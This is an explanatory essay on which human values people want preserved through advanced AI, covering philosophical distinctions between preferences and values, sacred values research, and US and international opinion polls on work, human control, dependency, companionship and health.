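# Which values people want preserved through advanced AI, and whose values should continue

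## What does it mean to preserve values through advanced AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of the work that people do now, take over many of their decisions, and perhaps share the future with them or inherit it. The question of preserving values through advanced AI is which of the things people care about should survive these changes, and in what form. Social scientists study part of this question with surveys and experiments. Philosophers have argued about other parts, such as what is good for its own sake, since ancient Greece. Most of the key terms have several meanings.

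Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That is a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution was far larger than any caused by the Black Death or the two world wars. The definition is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that machines that outperform people in a wide array of jobs might qualify, though it is far from clear how such advances would add up to an industrial revolution.

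*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, November 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI had dramatically sped up AI development at Anthropic, along with less alarming evidence from its rival OpenAI. By the most aggressive estimates in the paper, an AI could train a more powerful successor on its own as soon as the summer of 2027.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defines alignment roughly as getting an AI system to act reliably on the values of one or more people. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into a technical part (how to build values or principles into a machine so that it does what it should) and a normative part (which values or principles to build in). Preservation belongs mostly to the normative part, because a system that follows its instructions perfectly can still destroy values that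 its instructions leave out.

### Preferences, values and final values

Suppose a hospital porter's employer buys machines that can do her rounds. The employer offers to keep paying her whether or not she comes in, but she would rather come in.

That is a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective and comparative, always of the form "this person prefers X to Y". A preference does not include the reason behind it. The porter may wrongly believe that the pay will stop after a year. She may simply be used to the early shift. Or she may value being needed, and judge any way of spending a day by whether somebody would miss her.

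A value is what a person or group holds to be important and uses to judge options and preferences. A hospital porter might want to keep her job because she values being needed, and the same value might lead her to give it up to look after a grandchild. Satisfying her preference therefore may not honour her value. If the hospital keeps her on to walk the corridors behind a machine that can do the work without her, she still has the job but is no longer needed.

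*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values more strictly, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. In the paper's example, someone is picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it has to allow the closeness the friendship calls for. Only the wish for closeness counts as a value, because only closeness is something the chooser wants to honour or cherish.

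Final value is the worth a thing has for its own sake, not for what it brings about. The usual way to find it is to keep asking "What's good about that?", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) does with the goodness of helping others. If the porter says she wants to be needed because it keeps her from being lonely, she wants it for the company, which she might find elsewhere. If she says that it just is good to be needed, she is treating it as a final value, though she could be wrong. Gabriel mentions the person who gives up relationships and health to count the blades of grass in a field. Some philosophers say that such a goal is worthless however sincerely held, while others deny that reason can judge ultimate ends at all.

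*A Distinction in Value* (1999) sets out the claim, which Christine Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill all defend, that some things are valuable for their own sake because of something outside them. Philosophers long assumed that this kind of value, called final value, must come from a thing's internal properties, and some still hold that view. Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. A perfect replica would have the same internal properties, but Lincoln would not have signed anything with it. If the claim is right, a machine that reproduces a thing exactly may still fail to preserve what was valuable about it.

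Much of the research on alignment does not draw these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not specify whose values the system should follow. I would not rely heavily on the exact figures.

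The search began from four heavily cited papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, so some of the tilt towards preferences comes from the search itself. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined values. The margins are wide despite these limitations.

Preferences are practical to work with because behaviour supplies plenty of data about them and economists have studied them for a long time. But as the porter's case shows, preferences alone don't reveal the reasons behind a choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that when someone puts career before relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. A natural fix is to ask what a person would prefer if she were rational and fully informed, which would correct the porter's mistake about her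 pay. Somebody then has to decide what counts as full information, or which pressures disqualify a choice, and the paper argues that a preference ranking alone can't settle either question.

### People, ways of life, and values themselves

"Preserve" can apply to people, to the ways of life and institutions they share, or to the values they live by. A plan that preserves one of these may lose the others.

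Imagine a coastal village whose families have built wooden boats for generations. Automated yards start building better boats at a tenth of the price. The villagers share in the new wealth, live longer and take up other activities, and after fifty years nobody alive can build a boat by hand. The community has survived and lost its craft, but it is less clear whether it has kept its values. The villagers may now take the same pride in gardening or music, or they may no longer care as much about careful work.

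In another version of the story, an epidemic leaves no one in the village, but the machines keep working. They build to the old standard and scrap any hull that a careful builder would have been ashamed of. The work still follows an ideal, but no people are left to share it. Successionists, who think that replacing humanity with suitable artificial successors would be acceptable or good, may see something worth having in that yard, while others will see an elaborate memorial.

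An institution can also outlast the purpose people founded it for. Edelman and colleagues trace how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score inside a recommendation system, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. They describe a similar change in schools, where political pressure fixes attention on test scores and the aim of raising creative or well-rounded citizens goes unspoken. Keeping every school open would not bring that aim back. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align institutions along with AI systems, because they do not expect well-behaved AI to be enough.

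Preserving a value such as friendship could mean that people go on believing in it or that they go on having friends. A lonely society could still believe in friendship. Preserving a value also doesn't require keeping it exactly as it is. Edelman and colleagues point to the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it in the name of universal dignity, which few people would now want to undo. They distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by manipulation or outside pressure. Trying to preserve values without making this distinction risks lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes practically impossible to change.

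### Three uses of "sacred"

In its religious use, the word describes what a religion sets apart from ordinary life, such as a shrine, a day of rest or a text. An outsider can recognise this practice of setting things apart without sharing the faith.

Psychologists call a value "sacred" or "protected" if its holder will not trade it for money or other ordinary goods, and experiments can test whether the holder keeps refusing. Such a value need not be religious, since an atheist may refuse to sell her vote at any price. She may rank keeping the vote above every sum of money, or she may decline to compare the two. Declining to compare them is a problem for the standard theory of preference, which usually assumes completeness, meaning that for any options A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person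 who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. More information might not help her, because the two losses may have no common measure.

The word can also mean inviolable in itself, regardless of what anyone is willing to trade. Immanuel Kant held that rational beings have a dignity "above all price". This is better read as a claim about how we may treat such beings than as a claim that each contains an infinite amount of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if each rational being had infinite intrinsic value, our world would be the best of all possible worlds because it contains rational beings, and Kant rejected that conclusion.

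The difference affects what to preserve. A very large quantity of value is a reason to produce more of it, and perhaps to replace one bearer of that value with two others, whereas a limit on how a bearer may be treated forbids the replacement. Many philosophers understand rights as such limits, which individuals hold as claims against the collective and which are not simply added into the total value. Gabriel suspects that these limits may be hard to guarantee in machines that learn by maximising a numerical reward.

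The three uses often overlap, but none implies the others. For example, a church may deconsecrate a chapel and sell it, and a football supporter may refuse any offer for a scarf that has no special moral standing. Slave markets put prices on people who, on Kant's view, had a dignity above price.

### What people want kept and what ought to be kept

Which values people want to keep is a factual question that a good survey can answer, within a margin of error, for the population it samples. But no survey can settle which values ought to be kept, and for whom, because that is a moral question. As Gabriel argues, people can be mistaken, so what they do and believe does not establish what we ought to do.

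Some mistakes are about facts, like the porter's belief about her pay, but people can also be mistaken about what to value. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation, and so want less than they could fairly claim. If portering was the only source of respect open to the porter, she may value it partly because she was denied others. People also have preferences about how others live. Some of these are malicious, and a majority may want a minority's customs gone. Whole societies have accepted serious injustices as normal. Gabriel concludes that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality, because we may be making similar errors.

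Someone who doubts that moral facts exist may ask what a majority could be wrong about. Gabriel thinks this question matters less than it seems, because in practice an AI would have to follow some set of beliefs about value whether or not moral facts support them. People would still have to choose between sets of beliefs, and they might still reject their present answer if they knew more.

Public opinion would matter even if a philosopher found the true moral theory. Gabriel argues that reasonable people would still disagree with it, and that building it into powerful machines over their objections could amount to domination. Voting treats people as equals, lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed, and may lead to better decisions. It can also give a decision legitimacy, which a sound argument alone does not. Some evidence suggests that people will accept a result they did not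 vote for. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about their values on three divisive topics, then asked them which values were wiser. About 89% thought the final result was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. This is encouraging about the procedure, but it does not show that the values people chose are wiser.

A majority also depends on who is counted, and a vote cannot settle who was entitled to take part in it. Surveys and elections reach only people alive now, usually in one country. Gabriel asks whether the interests of people not yet born, animals and other sentient life should count too. They are among those with the most at stake in a decision about what survives.

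## What do people say they want to keep?

Pollsters now regularly ask people how they feel about life with advanced AI. Most of the national surveys from 2025 and 2026 are American, and few include direct questions about what people want to keep. The questions are more often about hopes and fears, so readers have to infer what respondents value.

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll that comes closer than most to answering this question. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI developers describe as success. A world without work appealed to 20% of them, while 65% rejected it and 15% were unsure. Majorities also wanted humans to make all major decisions (68%), opposed legal rights for AI (72%) and viewed a future run by AI negatively (67%). Most (58%) said they would push an imaginary button to stop AI from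 advancing.

Teslo uses the poll to argue that Americans are rejecting AI even if it goes well. She sees an argument for a pause if building AI at the present speed leads directly to the developers' utopia. To show how unpopular a workless world is, she points out that almost as many voters (17%) supported the killing of a health insurance executive. The comparison doesn't tell us much, because one question was about a real event and the other was about a society nobody has lived in.

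Her summary also reduces each question to a few words. Someone who rejects "a world without work" might picture poverty, boredom, dependence on the government or losing their own job. Whether the 65% value work itself depends on which of these they had in mind.

### Work and purpose

In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti describes an earlier Blue Rose survey in which pollsters asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work. Few liked the idea of being free to follow their own interests instead. Even among young people and non-voters, who were the keenest, fewer than 30% thought it was a good thing. Most respondents agreed that jobs provide dignity and purpose, and more wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to pay a universal basic income, which everyone would receive whether or not they worked.

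Although they wanted to keep jobs, the same people were willing to change other parts of the economy. A plurality said that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems, and a larger group wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public.

For *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked American adults about purpose more directly. Given two statements, 64% chose the one saying that AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36% chose the one saying that AI will let us find greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks". Вікна's Ukrainian news report *Через ШІ люди ризикують втратити сенс існування* gives the sample as 1,500 adults.

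A respondent could believe both statements, that AI would replace people in most tasks and that it would free them from most *routine* tasks. A nurse, for example, might welcome AI taking over the paperwork but dread it taking over patient care. The shares also add up to 100%, so the result does not show whether anyone was undecided.

A question in a later Elon survey is more useful because it does not mention AI's effects. *Yapay zekâ daha çok işi yok edecek mi?* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, describes the results from 1,158 American adults, whom the research company SSRS questioned in August 2026. Among those with jobs, 70% called paid work very important to the meaning and purpose of their lives. Even more, 81%, called it very important to their role in the family, which suggests that providing for others is a large part of what they value in a job. When asked for predictions,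 83% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and 68% thought that most jobs would no longer pay enough for a good life.

The largest survey comes from Anthropic (2026), a company that builds AI. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 or over online in November and December 2025, with the sample weighted to match the American population. From a list of 20 possible harms, respondents flagged each one that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss worried the most people, at 64%. That figure counts everyone above the lowest point of the scale, so it includes people who were only somewhat worried.

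Among people who use AI every day at work, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use it. Daily users may have learned how much the systems still get wrong, or they may have jobs where AI helps. Anthropic also asked how much AI people would like for each of 14 tasks in their own jobs. For most tasks, a majority wanted none. Even for research and data analysis, where respondents rated AI most highly, nearly half wanted none.

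Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. TIME (2026) reports a survey of just over 1,000 people in 60 countries, in which 52% would rather live in a world of guaranteed jobs and 39% in one of guaranteed income. The survey averaged fewer than twenty people per country, too few to describe any single country. In Britain, Duffy, Simperl and Cohen (2026) found that six in ten people expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, but this forecast is little evidence of why the jobs matter.

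The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked people in several world regions to choose between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income, and to give their reasons. Those who chose jobs talked mostly about identity, purpose and social connection. Some feared crime and drug problems in a society without work, which is a reason to value work for its effects rather than for itself. North America was the only region where the result was close, with 47.2% choosing jobs and 40.8% choosing income. That margin is much smaller than the one in the newer Blue Rose poll. The offer of a guaranteed income may explain part of the difference, because it makes losing work look less bad.

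### Human decision-making

The Blue Rose finding that 68% want humans to make all major decisions fits with what Americans say about particular decisions. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by phone in March. Eighty percent would not be willing to have a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% would.

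Americans in the poll were more divided over military uses of AI. A slight majority (51%) opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, with 36% in favour, and people split almost evenly over using it for military surveillance. They objected most strongly to taking orders from AI.

By contrast, Beliefnet reports that 41% of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 in a Haskins Emerging Issues Center survey supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. In the same survey, 35% would give AI control of the world's largest militaries. Youth alone can't explain this, because the youngest generation in the Quinnipiac poll opposed AI choosing military targets by 69% to 24%. The wording of the question about militaries probably matters more. It described the purpose as reducing deaths in war, so respondents were weighing human control against lives saved.

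Many AI experts expect human control to shrink, whatever the public wants. In a canvass of experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 82% said that AI will have a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and 56% expected it by then to influence, guide or control most or nearly all decisions. "Influence" is a broad term, though, and could include a satnav suggesting a route. The experts were also largely self-selected. The Center Square reports that the university invited more than 4,000 and that 386 answered at least one part, so the results should not be taken as the views of experts in general.

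Wanting humans in charge also doesn't settle which humans should be. Only 15% of the people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. 20% trusted the federal government, and 43% trusted independent experts, the highest share.

A differently worded poll on legal rights for AI gave much the same result as Blue Rose's. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Whether AI systems could have interests that count is a separate question, since a person might think they do and still want humans to control them.

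### Independent thought

Cognitive dependency, in which people rely on AI until they can no longer think for themselves, was the second most common fear among Anthropic's respondents, at 56%. In Elon's September survey, 55% were not confident that other people would keep the ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were confident.

This is part of a wider pessimism. In July 2025 Elon surveyed 1,005 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Methodology and topline findings*, 2025). The survey covered 12 human capacities, including individual agency, empathy and mental well-being, and for every one of them more people expected harm than benefit by 2035 (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Poll*, 2025). Experts whom Elon had asked earlier were pessimistic about nine of the 12 (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Public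 fears about the impact of AI systems*).

Yet Elon found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the week before its 2026 survey, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 51% said they felt lazy or were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% thought they were growing too dependent on the answers. Many also said that chatbots had helped them learn new things or make something better than they could have made alone. They seem to want this help while keeping the ability to manage on their own.

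To test whether the fear of dependency reflects experience, Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Regular use may reassure people, or people who rely on a tool may stop noticing that they do. A single survey isn't enough to determine which.

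Some people also worry that thoughts they develop with AI would not be their own. In *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 Americans whether a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI's help would still feel like their own. Of these, 22% agreed, 45% disagreed and the rest were neutral. People often take advice about their lives from friends, priests and books, but Verasight's result does not show how many would doubt that a purpose found that way was their own.

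### Human contact

In Elon's September survey, 69% said AI would weaken the bonds between people a lot (33%) or somewhat (36%). Similarly, when Anthropic asked people to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, therapy and relief from loneliness were among the least popular.

Some people have nevertheless begun to confide in machines. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found in May 2026 that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with language models. Quinnipiac asked more directly whether people had used AI for companionship, and 5% said yes. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with her sister would probably be counted in Elon's figure but might well answer no to Quinnipiac's question.

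Elon then surveyed 1,000 of these users about what the chatbots mean to them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا* reports that 59% preferred talking to friends or family, 27% valued the two equally and 11% preferred the AI. Thirty-one percent considered their chatbot a friend, and 39% sometimes told it things they told nobody else.

Most of them still put people first, even in a group selected for its emotional use of AI. But 38% no longer rate human conversation above conversation with AI, which would have been hard to predict from surveys where the general public ranked AI low as a cure for loneliness. People may not know how they will feel about a substitute until they have tried one. Some of the 38% may also have few friends to talk to, in which case their answers reflect what is available to them more than what they would choose.

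### Health, and the human doctor

The change Americans most clearly want from AI is better health. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of respondents put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes, twelve points more than chose helping people with disabilities.

Most people want a human involved in reading medical scans, even if AI is more accurate. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven better than a human at reading scans accurately. Given that, 81% would rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone, and only 3% on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, takes this as a sign of how little people trust AI.

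Many of the 81% may simply want the most accurate reading. The AI in the question is more accurate than a human, but not necessarily more accurate than a human and an AI working together, and a patient may reasonably think that two readers will catch more tumours than one. Respondents also give up nothing by choosing both. The 14% who would give up the more accurate reader are better evidence that some people want a human for reasons other than accuracy. To find out how many of the 81% agree with them, a pollster would have to attach a drawback to the human reader, such as a longer wait or a few more missed cancers. Experiments on objections that persist when AI works well do something close to this.

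People already mix the two. In Elon's survey, 49% of language model users said that AI had played a role in managing a medical condition. Americans as a whole are divided about AI's effect on health care. 45% told Quinnipiac that it will do more harm than good, and 43% said the opposite.

### What Americans agreed on without being asked about AI

People surveyed about AI will mostly mention things they think AI might threaten or improve. They're unlikely to mention freedom of religion, however much they care about it. For a baseline, it helps to look at research on people's values that wasn't about AI.

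The policy scholar Barry Bozeman studies "public values", the points on which a society broadly agrees about what citizens are entitled to, what they owe one another and the state, and what principles governments should follow. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology), John Nelson summarises one of Bozeman's surveys, which covered more than 2,000 US citizens. Over 90% supported free speech, religious freedom, equality between men and women, equal civil rights, bodily liberty and protection from physical harm. Over 80% supported protection of minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity and privacy.

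Bozeman's list partly overlaps with the AI surveys. Both include health, and economic opportunity is close to work, although having one doesn't guarantee the other. But most of Bozeman's list concerns rights and liberties, which barely feature among the top hopes and fears about AI. A plan that protected jobs, doctors and critical thinking could address those hopes and fears and still lose several things that nine in ten Americans support.

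People who agree on a value can also disagree about what to do. Bozeman asked citizens for their general views and also gave them short descriptions of decisions. They widely agreed about a handful of values but gave inconsistent answers when they had to apply them. If people apply such familiar values inconsistently, they are likely to do the same with "human control".

Nelson argues that values tend to hold steady while opinions about a new technology change quickly. Recent polls support the point about opinions. In April 2025, 56% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs, and eleven months later 70% did. It's more likely that people changed their minds about what AI can do than that they came to value work that much more.

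### How the questions shape the answers

Several polls have asked Americans whether to stop or slow AI, and the results depend heavily on the choices offered. In Blue Rose's poll, 58% chose the button. Two months earlier, the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults about a pause, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted one, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Anthropic's survey, 27% put slowing AI for safety among their top three measures. All four results may be accurate answers to the questions asked, but quoting only one can overstate or understate public support for slowing or stopping AI.

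Answers to questions about danger vary even more. Fewer than half of the people in Anthropic's survey were worried about AI "going rogue", and they cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Ten months had passed between the two surveys, and warnings from current and former Anthropic employees had been in the news. The question format may also have affected the answers, because Anthropic's respondents ticked items on a long list, while Quinnipiac's heard a question about human extinction.

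The wording of a forced-choice question can push people toward one answer. Gizmodo quotes an earlier Blue Rose question that asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose the workers, and it is surprising that this wording didn't produce a higher figure. Blue Rose often lets people answer that they are not sure, and 22% did so on a price controls question from its December 2025 surveys (Blue Rose Research, 2026). If Elon had offered that option, the 64% figure from its question about purpose might have been noticeably lower.

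Pollsters can instead ask open questions, which let people mention things that no pollster thought to list. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. The respondents use AI and see its potential, but concern about it is widespread among them. Analysts then have to sort such answers into categories, which brings back some of the pollster's judgement.

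The sponsors have interests too. Anthropic sells AI and has its own proposals for regulating it, which it describes as relevant to the findings. It published some unflattering results, such as the 15% who trust AI firms, so its interests are more likely to have influenced the choice of the 17 hopes and 20 fears, and the decision to count mild worry as worry. Elon's researchers have no product to sell, but they have spent years documenting fears about digital life, and a title like *Human Purpose in Peril* encourages readers to see the numbers as alarming.

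Even a well-designed question about fear measures a value only indirectly. A warehouse worker who hates his job may fear losing it because he needs the wages, and a hospital porter who wants to be needed would give the pollster the same answer. Elon's question about what a paid job means to people comes closer to separating these motives, so the 70% who called a job very important to meaning and purpose are stronger evidence that Americans value work than the 64% who fear job loss.

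Many people who fear that AI will take jobs may be worried about other people's work rather than their own. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those in work told Quinnipiac they were concerned about their own job becoming obsolete.

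## Which values do people refuse to trade, and does AI touch them?

When Quinnipiac asked Americans who should read their medical scans, respondents could choose the AI and the human together, so they didn't have to give anything up. Psychologists who study sacred values instead make people choose between something they care about, such as a forest, and a new hospital or a sum of money, and then keep raising the offer.

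### How psychologists detect a sacred value

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) argued that people refuse to trade a sacred or "protected" value because they follow rules about action. If a fisherman wants as many dolphins in the sea as possible, he should accept a net that kills ten whenever it saves a hundred. But if he follows a rule against killing dolphins, saving a hundred does not justify using the net, because he would be killing the ten himself.

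From this account, Baron and Spranca also predicted that people with a protected value would ignore quantities, judging it as wrong to clear one ancient forest as to clear two. These people would care about their own part in the act, not only whether it happens, and would think that everyone has the same duty, including those who don't recognise it. The thought of the exchange would anger them. They would also be prone to wishful thinking, insisting that nobody really has to choose between the forest and the hospital. In their studies, these properties did tend to accompany a refusal to trade.

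In a typical questionnaire, respondents read about an act, such as destroying a natural forest along with species that live nowhere else, and say whether it would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Those who say no benefit could be great enough count as having a protected value. But they give up nothing by answering this way, and their answer covers cases that few of them will have considered, such as clearing one forest to stop a fire from destroying ten.

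The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react when someone else considers such an exchange. In an experiment published in 2000, he and his colleagues had participants read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In one version, Robert can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant that will save a five-year-old boy, or use the money for equipment and salaries. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a life against money. In another version, Robert has one liver for two dying boys, which is a tragic trade-off because it sets one life against another.

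Participants were outraged when Robert kept the million dollars instead of saving the boy. More surprisingly, when he did save the boy, they thought less of him if he decided after long thought than if he decided at once. Hesitating suggests that he had a price in mind for the boy's life. When he had to choose between two dying boys, participants thought better of him for taking longer, which looks like respect for both lives.

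Reading about the taboo choice also made participants more willing to help with a campaign for organ donation. Tetlock calls this moral cleansing, meaning that people who have merely contemplated a forbidden exchange try to restore their sense of being decent. This reaction is hard to explain as an ordinary preference, since people don't usually feel a need to atone after reading about someone haggling over a car.

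### Offers of money to Israelis and Palestinians

The psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and their colleagues tested these ideas on people with far more at stake. In 2007 they reported experiments with about 600 Jewish settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students. They first identified the absolutists in each group. Absolutist settlers thought no benefit could ever justify giving up part of the land of Israel, and absolutist refugees thought the same about the right to return to homes in what is now Israel.

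Each participant then read one version of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version, the participant's side gave up something sacred in return for peace. Another version added a large sum of money. In a third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

Adding money to the deal made the absolutists report more anger and disgust, and more support for violence against it. If the land or the right of return were an ordinary good, the money should have made the deal more attractive. They were less opposed to the version in which the adversary made a symbolic sacrifice, although it gave them no material benefit.

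Tetlock's categories may explain this. Money makes the deal look like a sale. When the adversary also gives up something sacred, both sides face a tragic choice, which a person can accept without feeling bought.

The deals were hypothetical, and it is much easier to say you would support violence than to take part in it. People in a long conflict may also have read an offer of money as an insult from an enemy, which would anger them even if the land were not sacred. But the same researchers and others later found a similar backfire over Iran's nuclear programme, among a small minority of Iranians. The programme is only decades old and has no holy sites, so a sacred value can form within a lifetime, and its object can be a technology.

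### How refusals weaken

Baron and Sarah Leshner tested some of these refusals by asking people to think of cases in which the benefits would be great enough to justify violating their protected values. People often found one and then held those values less absolutely. Although participants had claimed that quantity made no difference, they expressed fewer protected values when the violation was smaller or less likely. When two protected values conflicted, participants resolved the conflict much as they would any other. They also tended to feel that such conflicts do not happen in reality, the wishful thinking that Baron and Spranca had predicted.

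Even indifference to quantity depends on how researchers ask. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, measured preferences in two ways. People with protected values again paid less attention to quantity than others did under one method, but paid more under the other. Both results make sense for someone who cares deeply about a river's fish. She may reject a deal that treats the fish as merchandise, yet still want to save as many as she can when nobody mentions a deal.

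Bartels (2008) found something similar about moral rules. When participants judged a harmful decision on its own, their approval depended partly on which rules they endorsed. When they saw both options side by side, the total harm affected their approval, and it no longer mattered whether someone caused the harm or allowed it.

However, some refusals are steadier than ordinary preferences. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, described the same environmental outcomes to some people as gains and to others as losses. The wording clearly affected participants with few protected values but not those with strong ones. Participants with strong protected values also tended to feel more obliged to act than forbidden from acting, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a protected value is mainly a rule against doing something.

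Tetlock thinks that people often escape a taboo trade-off by redescribing it. If Robert refuses to fund the transplant to save money, he looks monstrous. If he refuses because the same million dollars will vaccinate thousands of children, he faces a tragic choice, and many people will forgive him. Officials can also make the choice look routine by describing it in terms of costs and benefits. The new description can be misleading, but it can also correct the original one, since hospital budgets also pay for other patients.

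Sacred values can also erode without anybody proposing a trade. In seven studies with nearly 2,800 participants, Rachel Ruttan and Loran Nordgren tested what happens when people see others use a sacred value for their own gain, as when a company invokes patriotism or environmental protection to sell products. Afterward, participants considered the value less sacred and were less willing to donate to causes connected with it. In the last study, they also resisted trade-offs less. Ruttan and Nordgren argue that such use changes people's sense of how others treat the value, but causes too little outrage to make them defend it.

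A person might therefore refuse an open offer to trade away a value and still lose her attachment to it through years of advertising. The studies measured reactions soon after exposure, so they can't show how long the weakening lasts. None of them involved AI, but a firm that markets a chatbot as a loyal friend uses friendship in much the same way.

### Moral opposition to AI

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the tests for protected values to AI. They first analyzed news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified crops, two technologies that people have long opposed on moral grounds. In a summary reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, says that they analyzed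 69,890 headlines and that the sharpest spike came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Headlines show how journalists write, but readers may think differently.

Researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, 6% to 44% of participants were opposed. Most of these opponents said they would still object if AI proved safe and beneficial (consequence insensitivity). Most were also insensitive to quantity, and thought the use would be wrong everywhere, whatever local people believed.

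If "most opponents" means just over half of them, unconditional objectors are about 3% of Americans at the low end of the range and about 22% at the high end. The proportion of opponents who object unconditionally also seems to vary between uses. In an early version of the preprint, which had only two studies, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use.

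A person who objected to one use of AI tended to object to the others. The researchers used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for finding hidden attitudes behind people's answers to many questions, and found that a single attitude explained the answers best. They conclude that opponents have a general moral feeling about AI rather than weighing the risks and benefits of each use separately. But a single attitude could also come from a single reason. Someone who believes that companies built these systems on other people's writing and pictures without permission has the same complaint about all four uses.

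The best evidence that the objections are serious comes from behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants whose moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. Avoiding AI meant giving up a benefit, which answering a survey does not require. The result does not prove that moral conviction caused the difference, however. People who moralize AI may also have less practice with it or trust its grading less, and the stakes were small compared with a job or a medical diagnosis.

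Moralizers mostly defended their position in practical terms. Inzlicht infers from this that the arguments come after the feeling, and says that when a person's three objections fail one after another, an observer is probably watching "someone feel". He must be right in some cases. But people often choose the reasons they expect their listener to accept. A colleague who thinks AI degrades her craft may mention water use first because it sounds less personal, and refuting that point would not answer her objection about the craft.

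### Occupations that stay off limits

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, wanted to separate people who reject AI in a job because it performs badly from people who would reject it however well it performed. Each of 2,357 American adults rated about ten occupations from a list of 940, giving 23,570 ratings. Participants first said whether AI, with its present abilities, should take over the job's core tasks. They then imagined an AI that outperformed humans at those tasks and cost much less.

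For 30% of occupations, a majority supported automation with AI's present abilities. With the better and cheaper AI, the share rose to 58%. These are percentages of occupations, not of Americans who accept automation. The results are also much more favourable to AI than the polls about a world without work. A respondent can accept the automation of hundreds of occupations, considered one at a time, and still dread a society where all of them have gone.

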